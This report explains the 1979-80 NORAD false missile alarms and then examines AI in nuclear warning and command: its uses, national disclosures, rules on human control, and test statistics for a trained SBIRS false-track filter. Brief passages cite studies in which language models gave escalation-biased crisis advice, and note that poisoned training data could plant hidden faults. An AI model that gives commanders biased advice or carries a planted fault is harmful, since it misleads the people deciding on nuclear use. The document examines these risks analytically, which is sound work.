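According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded on 5 June, the cause was still unknown. NORAD had added a program to recognize a repeat of the error and stop the false data from going out. The command posts also kept a telephone line open so that staff could quickly overrule a false display. Engineers then ran the computers in the same configuration as on 3 June to try to reproduce the fault.

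The engineers reproduced the fault on the afternoon of 6 June, but the false warnings again reached the live screens. The separate test site was not yet open, so the engineers were looking for the fault on the country's live warning system. The new program, written no more than three days earlier to detect this fault, gave a false pass because it did not immediately identify the error. Nobody had yet established the cause, so the programmers presumably had to guess what the next corrupted message would look like.

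Strategic Air Command sent its crews to start their engines again. NORAD said it had no confidence in the displays, and the missile display conference ended about two minutes after it began. The incident probably did not lead to a threat assessment conference, although GAO lists one for that day. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, states that the incident stayed below that level. Stray numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes, and the bomber alert lasted 17 minutes.

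The chip is the probable cause, though the evidence has gaps. Ford Aerospace, a contractor on the system, concluded that the 74175 chip was responsible. Four separate analyses ruled out tarnish on its pins. A Pacific Command history, published by the National Security Archive, says that the 46-cent part "simply wore out". But in July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests. An intermittent fault can easily fail to reappear in testing, but a chip that wrote only 2s would not explain the false reports of 9,000 missiles on 28 May or six on 6 June. Inspectors who checked more than 3,000 wires in the system also found wiring errors, though Hart and Goldwater do not connect these with the false alarms.

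### The repairs, and what happened afterwards

After 6 June, NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, but this meant losing some displays for assessing an attack in detail. It then made more lasting changes, some of them to address weaknesses unrelated to the chip.

| Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|
| The line test had the format of an attack warning | A new test message that reported only the state of the lines |
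| NORAD could not see its outgoing messages | A display of outgoing data, and an alarm whenever a real warning message went out |
| A message could change while the computers were preparing it | Programs that traced each message and compared the output with the input |
| Checks for corruption between sender and receiver were too weak | Parity and cyclic redundancy checks, which add a short code so that a receiver can detect altered data |
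| Strategic Air Command alerted its crews on any sign of attack | An instruction to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data first, under most conditions |

The new format was perhaps the most valuable change because it did not depend on detecting errors. The test message no longer had a field for the number of missiles, so a stray digit could not make it report an attack. Message tracing and the cyclic redundancy check covered different stages. If a computer changes a zero to a 2 before it calculates the code, the code will match the wrong digit, and only a comparison with the original data will expose the error.

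The last repair was a set of orders, issued in June 1980, that barred commanders from raising the readiness of their forces on computer-generated warnings alone. They also needed confirmation from direct sensor data. This made a repeat of the 3 June false alarm less likely, but in a real attack any delay would have left bomber crews with less time to escape. For that reason, Hart and Goldwater had called the early alert of the crews prudent.

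In 1981, the GAO described the failures of November and June as preventable. It concluded that false alerts caused by test data "should not recur" now that testing took place elsewhere, and it expected the new message checks to prevent failures like June's as well. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), it told Congress that NORAD had addressed the problems but "the false events have not stopped".

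The published summary of the 1985 testimony does not describe these events, so they may have had other causes. Bruce Blair also wrote that warning failures continued after 1980, but without triggering alert measures. If so, the repairs may have done more to contain errors than to prevent them. GAO found in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those of other commands still processed data differently. This would have made it harder to interpret a comparison between screens, which had helped officers on 3 June.

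### Good design, good judgment or luck

Hart and Goldwater accepted that more false alerts would come, but wrote that "in a real sense the total system worked properly" because people had correctly judged the false data and prevented any irrevocable step. They rejected any suggestion that the United States had been close to nuclear war. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) made a similar point to the Secretary of State, comparing the computer to a burglar alarm with no direct role in decisions to retaliate. He also wrote that each alarm had lasted about three minutes, far less than the half hour that Brown reported to Carter for 3 June.

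Brown was less calm in private than in the statements he drafted for the public. On 7 June he told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". He also wanted to make the repairs with as little publicity as possible. Six days later, in *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), he suggested telling the press that human safeguards would "catch all false alerts no matter how they are generated". These statements are compatible, since one is about computers and the other about people, but a few successes by the human safeguards cannot support a promise about every future false alert. In July, Brown warned Carter to be prepared for another one.

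Critics thought officials took too much comfort from the outcome. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were not rare and that he was disturbed by the "complacency" about them. Scott Sagan, the Stanford political scientist, argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting that the organization had designed parts of the system badly. GAO's findings partly support Sagan, because the agency attributed the June failures to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. It also wrote that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis.

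Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, accepts that the checks are fairly good but argues that short decision times leave too much to chance. He quotes former Defense Secretary William Perry, who asked what would have happened if the same faults had occurred during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Like Sagan, Wright raises the possibility of a real Soviet launch during a false alarm. The Soviet Union was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year. If the tests were spread evenly over the year, the chance of one starting during the 33-minute alarm on 3 June was about 1 in 300. Most tests were also easy to recognize as harmless. A political crisis seems more dangerous, since it can last for weeks and would affect how officers interpreted everything on their screens.

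The details of the two faults support a position between these two views. Officers did judge the data well, but they could do so because satellites and some radars sent data directly to their posts, bypassing NORAD's computers. In November, this direct data exposed a simulated attack that otherwise looked real. In June, the fault also produced absurd and inconsistent numbers, which made it easier to recognize. A fault that showed every post the same plausible attack would not have given officers that clue. If it had also corrupted the direct sensor data, even careful officers would have had little to compare the warning with.

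Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" on 3 June after officers had decided that the data were false. They asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one. A crew that has learned to dismiss strange displays is less likely to cause a war by mistake, but also more likely to miss an attack.

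### The telephone call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms is hard to date. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote in his 1996 memoir that William Odom, a military assistant, woke National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Odom called again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he assumed that everyone would soon be dead. He was a minute away from telephoning the President when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

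Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, which points to 9 November 1979, and the National Security Archive used that date in 2012. Wright and Kimball both give 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, since that alarm began shortly before 2:30 a.m. in Washington. Stray 2s might also have produced the figure of 2,200. A heading in a later National Security Archive collection quotes Odom as saying he had monitored the June call "last night" and found it eerie.

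But the rest of the story fits June poorly. The threat assessment conference that night began after NORAD had judged the data false and lasted only about eight minutes, leaving little time for three increasingly alarming calls. Odom also received a 4 a.m. call on a third night, 3 October 1979, though Brzezinski was not on it. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, and one of them may have combined details from several nights. June is the more likely date for the call, but the number of missiles and the one-minute margin are too uncertain to use as evidence of how close the United States came to retaliating.

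### What the historical record can show

This confusion persists partly because so many documents stayed secret. The public did not know about the false display of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published Pentagon records in 2012. The Archive also published another Pentagon memo from June 1980, *False Missile Alerts* (Department of Defense, 1980). A government appeals panel declassified it in January 2025 but still withheld some passages. Even the participants' summaries disagree about times and which forces went on alert.

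The record also comes mostly from the United States. Congress published its investigations of NORAD within a year or so, while what is known about the 1983 Soviet alarm comes largely from two officers who spoke years later. China has published nothing comparable. The longer list of American false alarms may only reflect greater openness, so it is weak evidence that American systems were less reliable.

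The American records don't give a rate of computer errors either. Hart and Goldwater counted conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, but NORAD kept no record of false data from its computers and communications equipment before June 1980. Its spokesmen estimated that the equipment produced false data two or three times a year. Some of the earlier cases were serious enough to reach senior officials. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) told Brzezinski about a seven-minute threat assessment conference on 21 June 1978, which ended when NORAD found a computer mistake in a radar system. That radar was one of the last in the warning sequence, so an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start. The conference was the third of its kind that year and predates the senators' count.

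The known cases show that errors can begin in sensors, test equipment or communication lines, and that a check written for a known fault can miss it. They are much weaker evidence of how likely an accidental war was. At least seven threat assessment conferences took place between January 1978 and June 1980, and none led to a launch. If each had carried a one-in-three chance of ending in a mistaken launch, all seven would still have ended safely about 6 percent of the time, so the count alone can barely rule out even a risk that high. The real risk was surely far lower, because many people and decisions stood between a conference and a launch order.

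The record contains even less information about missed launches. A false alarm leaves logs and alerted crews, and sometimes leads to a Senate investigation. If the system failed to report a foreign test launch, no conference would have taken place, so the failure would not appear in the senators' count of conferences.

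## Where AI is entering nuclear warning and command, and the rules on it

In 1979 and 1980, officers identified false warnings by comparing screens and telephoning other command posts. AI could now make some of those comparisons and help with other tasks between the first infrared detection and sending an order. Governments disclose little about where they use AI. The public evidence consists of a few systems in use, a few in development, a number of proposals, and many cases where an analyst infers that a system probably contains AI because AI would be useful there.

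Some of the confusion comes from how broadly the term "AI" is used. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, states that simpler forms of AI already work in early-warning sensors but gives no example. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes today's warning equipment as semi-automated and writes that people still interpret its output. Software that applies fixed rules would fit both descriptions, so the common claim that AI is already in missile warning does not show that a trained model sorts live detections.

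### Seven uses, from sensor to order

| Use | Clearest public example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering detections | Track filter for the US Space Force | In development in 2024 |
| Combining sensors | Pentagon plan to merge satellite, radar and intelligence data | Proposed; bids due September 2026 |
| Spotting faulty equipment | Search for odd patterns in sensor readings | Proposed by researchers |
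| Summarizing intelligence | US analysis during the 2026 war with Iran | In use, outside nuclear command |
| Suggesting options | Pentagon trials of generative AI | Trials, not specific to nuclear command |
| Managing communications | Cybersecurity for American NC3 | Under way; AI in radios and terminals only inferred |
| Maintaining software | Pentagon trials of generative AI | Trials, not specific to nuclear command |

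Filtering out false detections is the use of AI closest to the warning itself. Northrop Grumman, a defense contractor, was developing software in 2024 that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false tracks. Agahi also proposes comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches. American satellites already made this comparison in 1980, so the new part would be a model that learns which differences matter.

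FORGE, the Space Force's new ground system, would be a natural place for such a filter because it processes the infrared data centrally. But this is an inference, since a central system can combine and display data without any trained model. Adopting one for strategic warning is not evidence that AI will be adopted with it.

The most ambitious public plan for combining sensors comes from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that DIU asked companies for software that could turn scattered sensor data into a continuously updated account of space and missile threats. The request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, lists the inputs as live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor data, maps and classified intelligence reports.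 The software would have to display new data within five seconds of arrival, preferably within two, and handle bursts of about five gigabytes a minute, roughly 200 times the normal flow.

DIU wants each alert to carry a confidence score. It wants the results sent to operators' screens and directly to other machines, where they could drive automated command systems. The alerts are supposed to work with an analyst "in the loop", who must act before anything happens; with a person "on the loop", who watches and can step in; or with no person at all.

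This is a request for proposals, and it mentions neither nuclear warning nor FORGE. Peck discusses it as a tool for missile defense, where operators must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. The military could still use it, or something like it, for nuclear warning, since the United States already uses the same satellites and ground stations for both regional and strategic warning. In that case, a tool that the Pentagon bought for missile defense, with a false-alarm rate acceptable for that purpose, could end up being used for nuclear warning.

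Combining sensor data and intelligence reports in one score also creates a new risk that an officer will count the same evidence twice, even when every sensor works correctly. Suppose the odds of an attack on a given night are 1 to 100,000, and a detection multiplies them by 100, to 1 to 1,000. The software also factors in an intelligence report that an enemy is preparing its missiles, which multiplies the odds by ten, to 1 to 100. A duty officer who has read the same report then multiplies by ten again and acts as though the odds were 1 to 10.

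DIU's requirements include "data provenance", a record of where each piece of information came from. An officer with time to read it could notice the overlap. The record would also help to preserve dual phenomenology, because a single score can hide whether infrared and radar each detected the missile. Richter and Tom saw this problem in Chinese work on merging sensor data.

AI might also help identify faulty equipment. Agahi suggests looking for unusual patterns in sensor readings, on the grounds that technical failures caused several past false alarms. The history only partly supports this argument, because most of the best-documented alarms began with working sensors. A component probably did fail in June 1980, but a tool that examined only the incoming sensor data would have found nothing wrong. It would have had to examine the messages NORAD was sending out to catch that fault.

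Military AI is furthest along in intelligence analysis. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran. The output of these non-nuclear systems can reach the people who judge a nuclear warning. Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm of 1983 partly because it showed five missiles, fewer than he expected in a real attack. An officer who had just read an AI summary predicting a small opening attack might have believed the same alarm.

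There is less evidence about AI that suggests options to commanders. In December 2024 the Pentagon announced trials of generative AI for tasks ranging from command and decision support to software development. General Anthony Cotton, who then led STRATCOM, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions. He also spoke of bridging "the gap" to adopting it in nuclear systems, which suggests STRATCOM had adopted little by then.

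*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites research from 2024 and 2025 in which language models tended to favor escalation in simulated crises, possibly because their training text contains more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. The models in the 2024 experiments are now several generations old, so the results do not show how strong the tendency is today. They are still a reason for caution, because they show that a model can give fluent advice with a consistent bias that its users did not choose.

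In communications, Scharre and Depp say that work on AI has continued in the cybersecurity of American NC3. Saalman infers that AI could also be used elsewhere, including in the radio receivers and terminals that carry messages to bomber crews and the voice conferences that connect the President with commanders.

Software maintenance may be the least visible way for AI to enter nuclear warning systems. AI tools that write and review code could affect a system through routine updates, even if no official ever approved AI for nuclear warning. Trained models also need maintenance. DIU prefers suppliers that can support automated retraining and deployment, which would keep a model current with new missiles, but the model in use might then differ from the one testers approved.

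### What each country has disclosed

Saalman's survey, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in February 2026, is the fullest public comparison of the United States, China and India. She used official documents where they existed and otherwise relied on technical, industry and media reports, which far outnumber the official documents. Saalman acknowledges that these reports often don't show what the AI in a given system does, and some entries are inferred from what a system would need. The survey is therefore more useful for finding systems to investigate than for establishing what is in service.

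The United States publishes the most about its use of AI in nuclear weapons work. Many of its documented uses have little to do with missile warning, such as simulating how warheads age, planning aircraft maintenance and analyzing material from the nuclear laboratories. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models for purposes including nuclear security. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) judges warhead modeling less risky than AI in warning or decision support, because a modeling error does not reach a commander who has only minutes to act. A leak of weapons data from the modeling work would still be serious.

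In China, the state-owned missile maker CASIC had begun work by 2015 on recognizing targets with deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and on combining data from several radars. The Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles. These weapons maneuver in flight, so a computer cannot find the impact point by extending the path, as it can with a ballistic missile. Both projects are directly relevant to early warning, but research at an institute or academy may never be used in an operational warning system.

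Saalman also notes a report that China equipped its Jilin-1 observation satellite with AI in 2022 and achieved 95 percent precision in identifying small objects. In the technical sense, precision is the share of the software's identifications that are correct, so it does not measure how many objects the software missed. Assessing a missile warning system would require both figures for missiles.

The subject is almost completely absent from India's official documents. A 2022 Ministry of Defence publication on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear", and Saalman found Indian envoys to the United Nations unwilling to discuss the connection. India reportedly uses AI in missile production and may be adding it to systems that monitor equipment on warships, including nuclear vessels. Neither use is part of missile warning.

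Russia's best-known automated nuclear system, Perimeter, was built in the 1980s, before modern AI. Soviet engineers designed it to pass launch orders to surviving missiles if an attack destroyed the leadership. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to act before anything could launch. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would have to navigate by itself over very long distances. These projects show that Russia will accept some automation in its nuclear forces, but they don't show that its warning system uses trained models.

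Britain and France have promised human control over nuclear decisions but have published very little about their systems. In a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they and the United States promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. Britain's Defence AI Strategy of the same year promises human political control of its nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems, which leaves room for such use. Both countries keep missile submarines at sea that could retaliate after an attack, so they depend less on a few minutes of warning. Britain also hosts one of the main radars in the American warning network, so if the United States decided to filter radar data with AI, that could affect warnings that originate in Britain.

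### More time, or less

Agahi argues that AI could reduce false alarms, and the FAS memo argues that it could give leaders more time, because software could process satellite and radar data faster than analysts can. Saalman cites Chinese scholars who see similar benefits. Zhang, of Dalian Maritime University, wrote in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgment. Chen and Zhu argued in a 2018 Tsinghua University report that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when rival governments don't trust each other.

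How much time AI could save depends on what causes the delay. Faster software cannot shorten the wait for a missile to rise above the radars' horizon, but it could speed up assessment. According to Bruce Blair, Russian officers needed about eight minutes in 1995 to rule out a threat from the Norwegian research rocket. A program that correctly identified the rocket in one minute would have saved them seven minutes if they had believed its answer without spending that time checking it.

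Critics doubt that leaders would keep the extra time. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams warns that AI could shorten decisions until people had to rely on it to keep up. This could happen unintentionally if planners learn that an assessment takes one minute and design the next steps around that minute, leaving officers too little time to do the work without the software.

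Errors that nobody can explain are another concern. Lu, a former head of a Chinese research center on cyberspace governance, argues that the opacity of AI in nuclear control systems would make people doubt those systems in an emergency. FAS adds that an attacker could plant a hidden fault by tampering with training data, and that the fault could go unnoticed because large models are so complex. Engineers could trace wires and test components when a chip failed in 1980, but a model's error may be spread across millions of numbers, none of them wrong individually.

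Agahi worries mainly that a model may detect a launch correctly but be unable to determine whether it is a threat, because that depends on politics and military circumstances. She cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about AI-assisted targeting without adequate checks on the underlying intelligence. The comparison is limited because targeters choose whether and when to strike, while warning crews must respond to whatever their sensors detect. Minab is better evidence about the pressure to act quickly on unchecked information than about the accuracy of missile filters.

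Rivalry could make all these problems worse. Chen and Zhu warned in the same 2018 report that an arms race might push governments to deploy unsafe AI. They also worried that American AI could find and track the mobile missile launchers that China and Russia rely on to survive a first strike. A government that expects to lose its missiles has more reason to launch them early. AI that better filters out false alarms does not threaten launchers, so it could have the opposite effect on stability, even if it shares much of its technology with AI that tracks them.

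Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The general idea is an old one in deterrence theory. An enemy may doubt that a leader would carry out a terrible threat, but would have less reason to doubt that a machine would. Even if that is right, the same feature makes a false alarm so dangerous, because no one could persuade the machine not to retaliate against an attack that never happened.

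Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. Reviewing that argument in June 2026, they judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Three months later, Williams called AI's role in nuclear operations "an emerging reality". They disagree partly because Scharre and Depp are describing the Pentagon's priorities, while Williams includes intelligence, cyber and targeting tools that could influence a nuclear decision from outside nuclear command. The public record shows few dedicated nuclear programs, which supports Scharre and Depp. But it also supports Williams's point that the tools already in use elsewhere may matter more, since nobody has to approve them as nuclear systems.

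### Rules about the decision to launch

Governments have mostly responded with promises that people will stay in control. The four most relevant ones differ in what they cover.

| Rule | What it keeps under human control | Form |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Policy |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint political statement |
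| US defense act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | The execution of the President's decisions on nuclear use | Statement of policy in law |
| China's arms control white paper, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | Policy |

The American pledge of 2022 goes furthest, because it covers "informing" the President, which could include warning. Cotton repeated the pledge almost word for word in his March 2025 testimony. The Trump administration did not publish a new nuclear posture review that year, and Saalman found in February 2026 that it had not explicitly overturned the pledge. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon's directive asks only for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Michael Horowitz, who helped draft the directive as a Pentagon official, argues that the phrase "human in the loop" wrongly implies that somebody supervises a weapon all the way to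 its target.

The joint statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 was narrower but diplomatically more important. It affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, six months after the two governments' first official talks on AI had ended without a joint statement. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a commitment in their 2024 essay, call the statement a valuable first step.

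A year later, China's white paper returned to the broader phrase China had used at the United Nations in 2021, human control over "relevant" weapon systems. Saalman reads this as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and may be changing. The change in wording is weak evidence of a retreat, because a general document can leave out a specific promise without withdrawing it. The broader phrase could also cover more weapons than the previous year's wording. Neither version clearly applies to radars or warning satellites, because they are not weapons.

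Congress has also acted, though it has written little specifically about warning. FAS quotes section 1638 as protecting the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", which by its terms applies after the President has decided. A separate bipartisan bill introduced in 2023 also concerned the launch. It would have barred federal spending on a nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control.

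The defense act for fiscal 2026 is more general. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the act's notable provisions include a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models and a committee on the military's future use of AI. The framework could in principle cover warning software, depending on how the Pentagon applies it.

The defense bill for fiscal 2027 may add more rules. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over the use of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*), and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved it (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate committee had passed their versions of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in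 the House and Senate*), so the provision was not yet law.

A 2024 declaration from the REAIM summits on military AI also emphasizes human control over nuclear use. Sixty-three countries endorsed it, but China and India did not. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, a subject broader than the decision to launch. Such resolutions do not bind governments.

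### What the rules leave out

These rules have little effect on a warning filter. Suppose a trained model receives 1,000 detections, discards 990 as harmless and sends ten to a duty officer. The officer examines the ten, a commander judges the most worrying one, and the President decides what to do. A person is in the loop at every step after the filter, and the President's authority is intact. But nobody has looked at the other 990, so nobody had a chance to notice if one of them was a real launch.

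Under the practical reading of the 2022 pledge, people must make the important judgments using whatever the software gives them. This permits the filter and sets no standard for how good it has to be. A stricter reading would forbid the filter from discarding detections on its own, because discarding a launch affects what informs the President. But a person would then have to review all 1,000 detections, so the filter would save no work. The stricter reading would also rule out much older software, which has discarded signals by fixed rules for decades.

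The problem is similar when the filter passes a false track. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) observes that people who want a human in the loop presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. But Petrov's job was to judge a warning, and he had no launch authority. A government could give his job to a machine and still comply with the 2024 statement, as long as a person made the final decision.

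Williams reaches a similar conclusion, asking what meaningful human control would mean if leaders depended on AI assessments. People may also accept a machine's output too readily, a tendency called automation bias. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. For a warning filter, these could include a maximum rate of missed launches in tests, a requirement to keep raw sensor data available to officers, and a ban on retraining without a new review.

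### Risk assessments and fail-safe reviews

The FAS memo proposes setting such standards through a common risk assessment for AI in NC3 and in the care of the nuclear stockpile. STRATCOM, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and several other offices would write it, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply it. The assessment would have three main parts.

Evaluators would first measure how often a model produces false content, using data similar to what it would process in service. Public tests would not be enough, because the relevant data may be secret. Evaluators would then watch operators use the system when tired, distracted or under pressure. Finally, specialists would attack the system, for instance by corrupting its training data or feeding it inputs designed to mislead it, to learn how the model and its operators respond.

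The second part is the most valuable because it tests the people and the software together. An accurate model can still do harm if tired officers stop questioning it, and tests of the software alone would not reveal that. The first part needs some adjustment for missile warning, because FAS describes it mainly in terms of "confabulation", the tendency of generative AI to produce confident but false statements. A track filter does not generate text, so its equivalent errors are false tracks and missed launches, and evaluators would have to count both. The memo also does not specify how low the error rates must be before a commander may use the system.

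Williams defines fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how well a state has protected its nuclear and related systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Congress ordered an American review of this kind in the defense act for fiscal 2022. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct one that accounts for AI, starting with where and how AI is used and what weaknesses it brings.

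She argues that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest that the first assumption was already doubtful. They also suggest what a reviewer should ask about a new AI component. Can officers still see sensor data that has not passed through it? Could a test or a retrained model reach the live system? Does the component's backup depend on the same model or training data?

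A government could answer these questions without showing its systems to a rival. This makes fail-safe reviews easier to agree on than a treaty with inspections, but other governments would have to take the results on trust. FAS points out that states have no way to verify human control over one another's nuclear weapons. Checking a warning filter would be harder still, because satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not what software is running in a command post.

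## How a trained filter sorts launches from false tracks, and what its tests show

Nobody outside the US military can inspect the software in a warning center, but the Space Force has published some test results for one trained filter, called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. The filter is meant for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main American constellation of missile warning satellites. The idea won a 2022 staff competition at Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, and Northrop Grumman then developed the software.

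*Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) gives the most detailed official account. Space Force staff were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one. In a preliminary study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the software removed 80 percent of the false tracks and discarded no real events. Nearly all of what Sodders calls "false alarms" must have been false tracks that crews dismissed without warning anyone of an attack.

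The study is good evidence that the filter can save crews a lot of work, but much weaker evidence that it would pass a real attack on to them. Most of the reasons it is weaker apply to any test of a warning system.

### From hot spots to a score

Other software has to build a track before the filter can classify it. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) describes how this works in a newer American constellation. A processor picks out possible targets in the infrared images and links them into a two-dimensional track, which records the object's position, brightness and motion across the sensor's view. Ground software then combines tracks from satellites at different angles into a three-dimensional track.

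SBIRS data reach the filter by a different route but have the same geometric limit. A single satellite measures the direction of a hot spot but not its distance, so software has to estimate the object's speed and altitude. If the estimate is wrong, the filter's input is wrong too.

The SBIRS filter uses dozens of these measurements, or features, including motion, speed and altitude. The developers have not published what type of model it uses, but a simple version would score each track by adding up points. A track might gain three points for speeding up steadily and two for climbing, and lose four for staying in one place for five minutes, as a forest fire would.

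A trained model learns the points from archived tracks that people have already labeled real or false, so nobody has to choose them. Training adjusts the points to raise the scores of launches and lower the scores of false tracks. More flexible models can also learn combinations, such as speed and time since launch. A low speed is normal just after launch but suspicious a minute later.

The developers must then choose a threshold, and the filter rejects every track that scores below it. A higher threshold can remove more false tracks, but it can also miss more launches. The published accounts do not explain how the developers chose theirs, which affects what the study can show. If they had looked at all the scores and put the threshold just below the lowest-scoring launch, the filter would have discarded no launches in the study, however poor the model was. Developers normally avoid this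 by setting the threshold on one group of tracks and testing it on another.

The filter could still discard a real launch. Suppose the archive held 83 launches and the developers set the threshold just below the lowest score among them. If the next launch comes from the same population, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 84, so it has a 1 in 84 chance of scoring lowest, in which case the filter would probably discard it.

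The 80 percent figure is more informative, because choosing a threshold that keeps every launch does not guarantee it. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* web page, however, gives a reduction of 70 percent, based on archived SBIRS tracks. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reports that the higher figure applies to the satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which stay above roughly the same part of the Earth. SBIRS also has sensors in elongated orbits that cover the polar regions, and the filter may perform differently on their data.

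### Hidden tracks or labeled tracks

It is unclear what happens to a track that the filter rejects. According to the official description, the software will reduce the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that crews would not see rejected tracks. Kane, in *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*, compares the idea to a spam filter. But John Stengel, who directs the work at Northrop Grumman, told the trade publication C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would still show doubtful tracks to an operator, who would decide.

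Both accounts could be right if the software moves rejected tracks to a separate list, as an email program moves messages to a spam folder. A crew could open the list but would have little reason to. At 6,500 events a month, a new event appears about every seven minutes. If the crew can ignore the rejected tracks, it has a new event to review every 34 minutes.

So the benefit depends on people paying less attention to what the filter rejects. Labeling a rejected track is still safer than deleting it, because an officer who hears of a possible launch from a radar crew can go back and check the track. The Space Force could also hide rejected tracks in regional warning, where speed matters most, and keep them visible in nuclear warning.

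It is also unclear whether the filter is in service. Space Systems Command planned to accept it by March 2025, and Reim reported that operational use would begin that year. No public announcement appears to confirm that it did. In September 2025, a squadron in Colorado accepted new data-processing software for FORGE, the ground system that is taking over SBIRS data, but Space Operations Command did not mention the filter in its announcement. *Space Systems Command Funds Five Fight Tonight Solutions to Pressing USSF Challenges* (Sodders, 2026) does not mention it either, though that article was about the new winners of the 2026 competition. The filter may be operating without publicity, or the move to FORGE may have delayed it.

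### What a warning is worth when attacks are rare

Removing 80 percent of false tracks sounds as if it should make the remaining ones fairly trustworthy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a more modest answer. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there is a launch ÷ chance of the evidence if there is not)

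If the filter passes every launch and 20 percent of false tracks, a launch is five times as likely to pass as a false track (1 ÷ 0.2 = 5). Passing the filter therefore raises the odds that a track is real from 1:1,200 to 1:240. More than 99 percent of the tracks that pass are still false.

The same arithmetic applies to warnings of nuclear attack, where real cases are far rarer. Suppose a system produces two false attack warnings a year, and a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and always triggers a warning. Over 1,000 years, the system would produce 2,000 false warnings and one real one.

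| | False for each real one | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| SBIRS tracks, no filter | 1,200 | 0.08% |
| SBIRS tracks, 80% of false ones removed | 240 | 0.4% |
| Attack warnings, no filter | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Attack warnings, 80% of false ones removed | 400 | 0.25% |

The table depends heavily on how often attacks occur, which nobody knows. The 80 percent reduction is also generous for attack warnings, because the study measured ordinary false tracks, not computer faults like those at NORAD.

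The filter would still be worth having, because it would cut false attack warnings from two a year to one every two and a half years, giving leaders fewer chances to make a terrible mistake. But a President who received one of the remaining warnings should not be much more inclined to believe it. Officials may trust these warnings too much because they know AI has already screened them.

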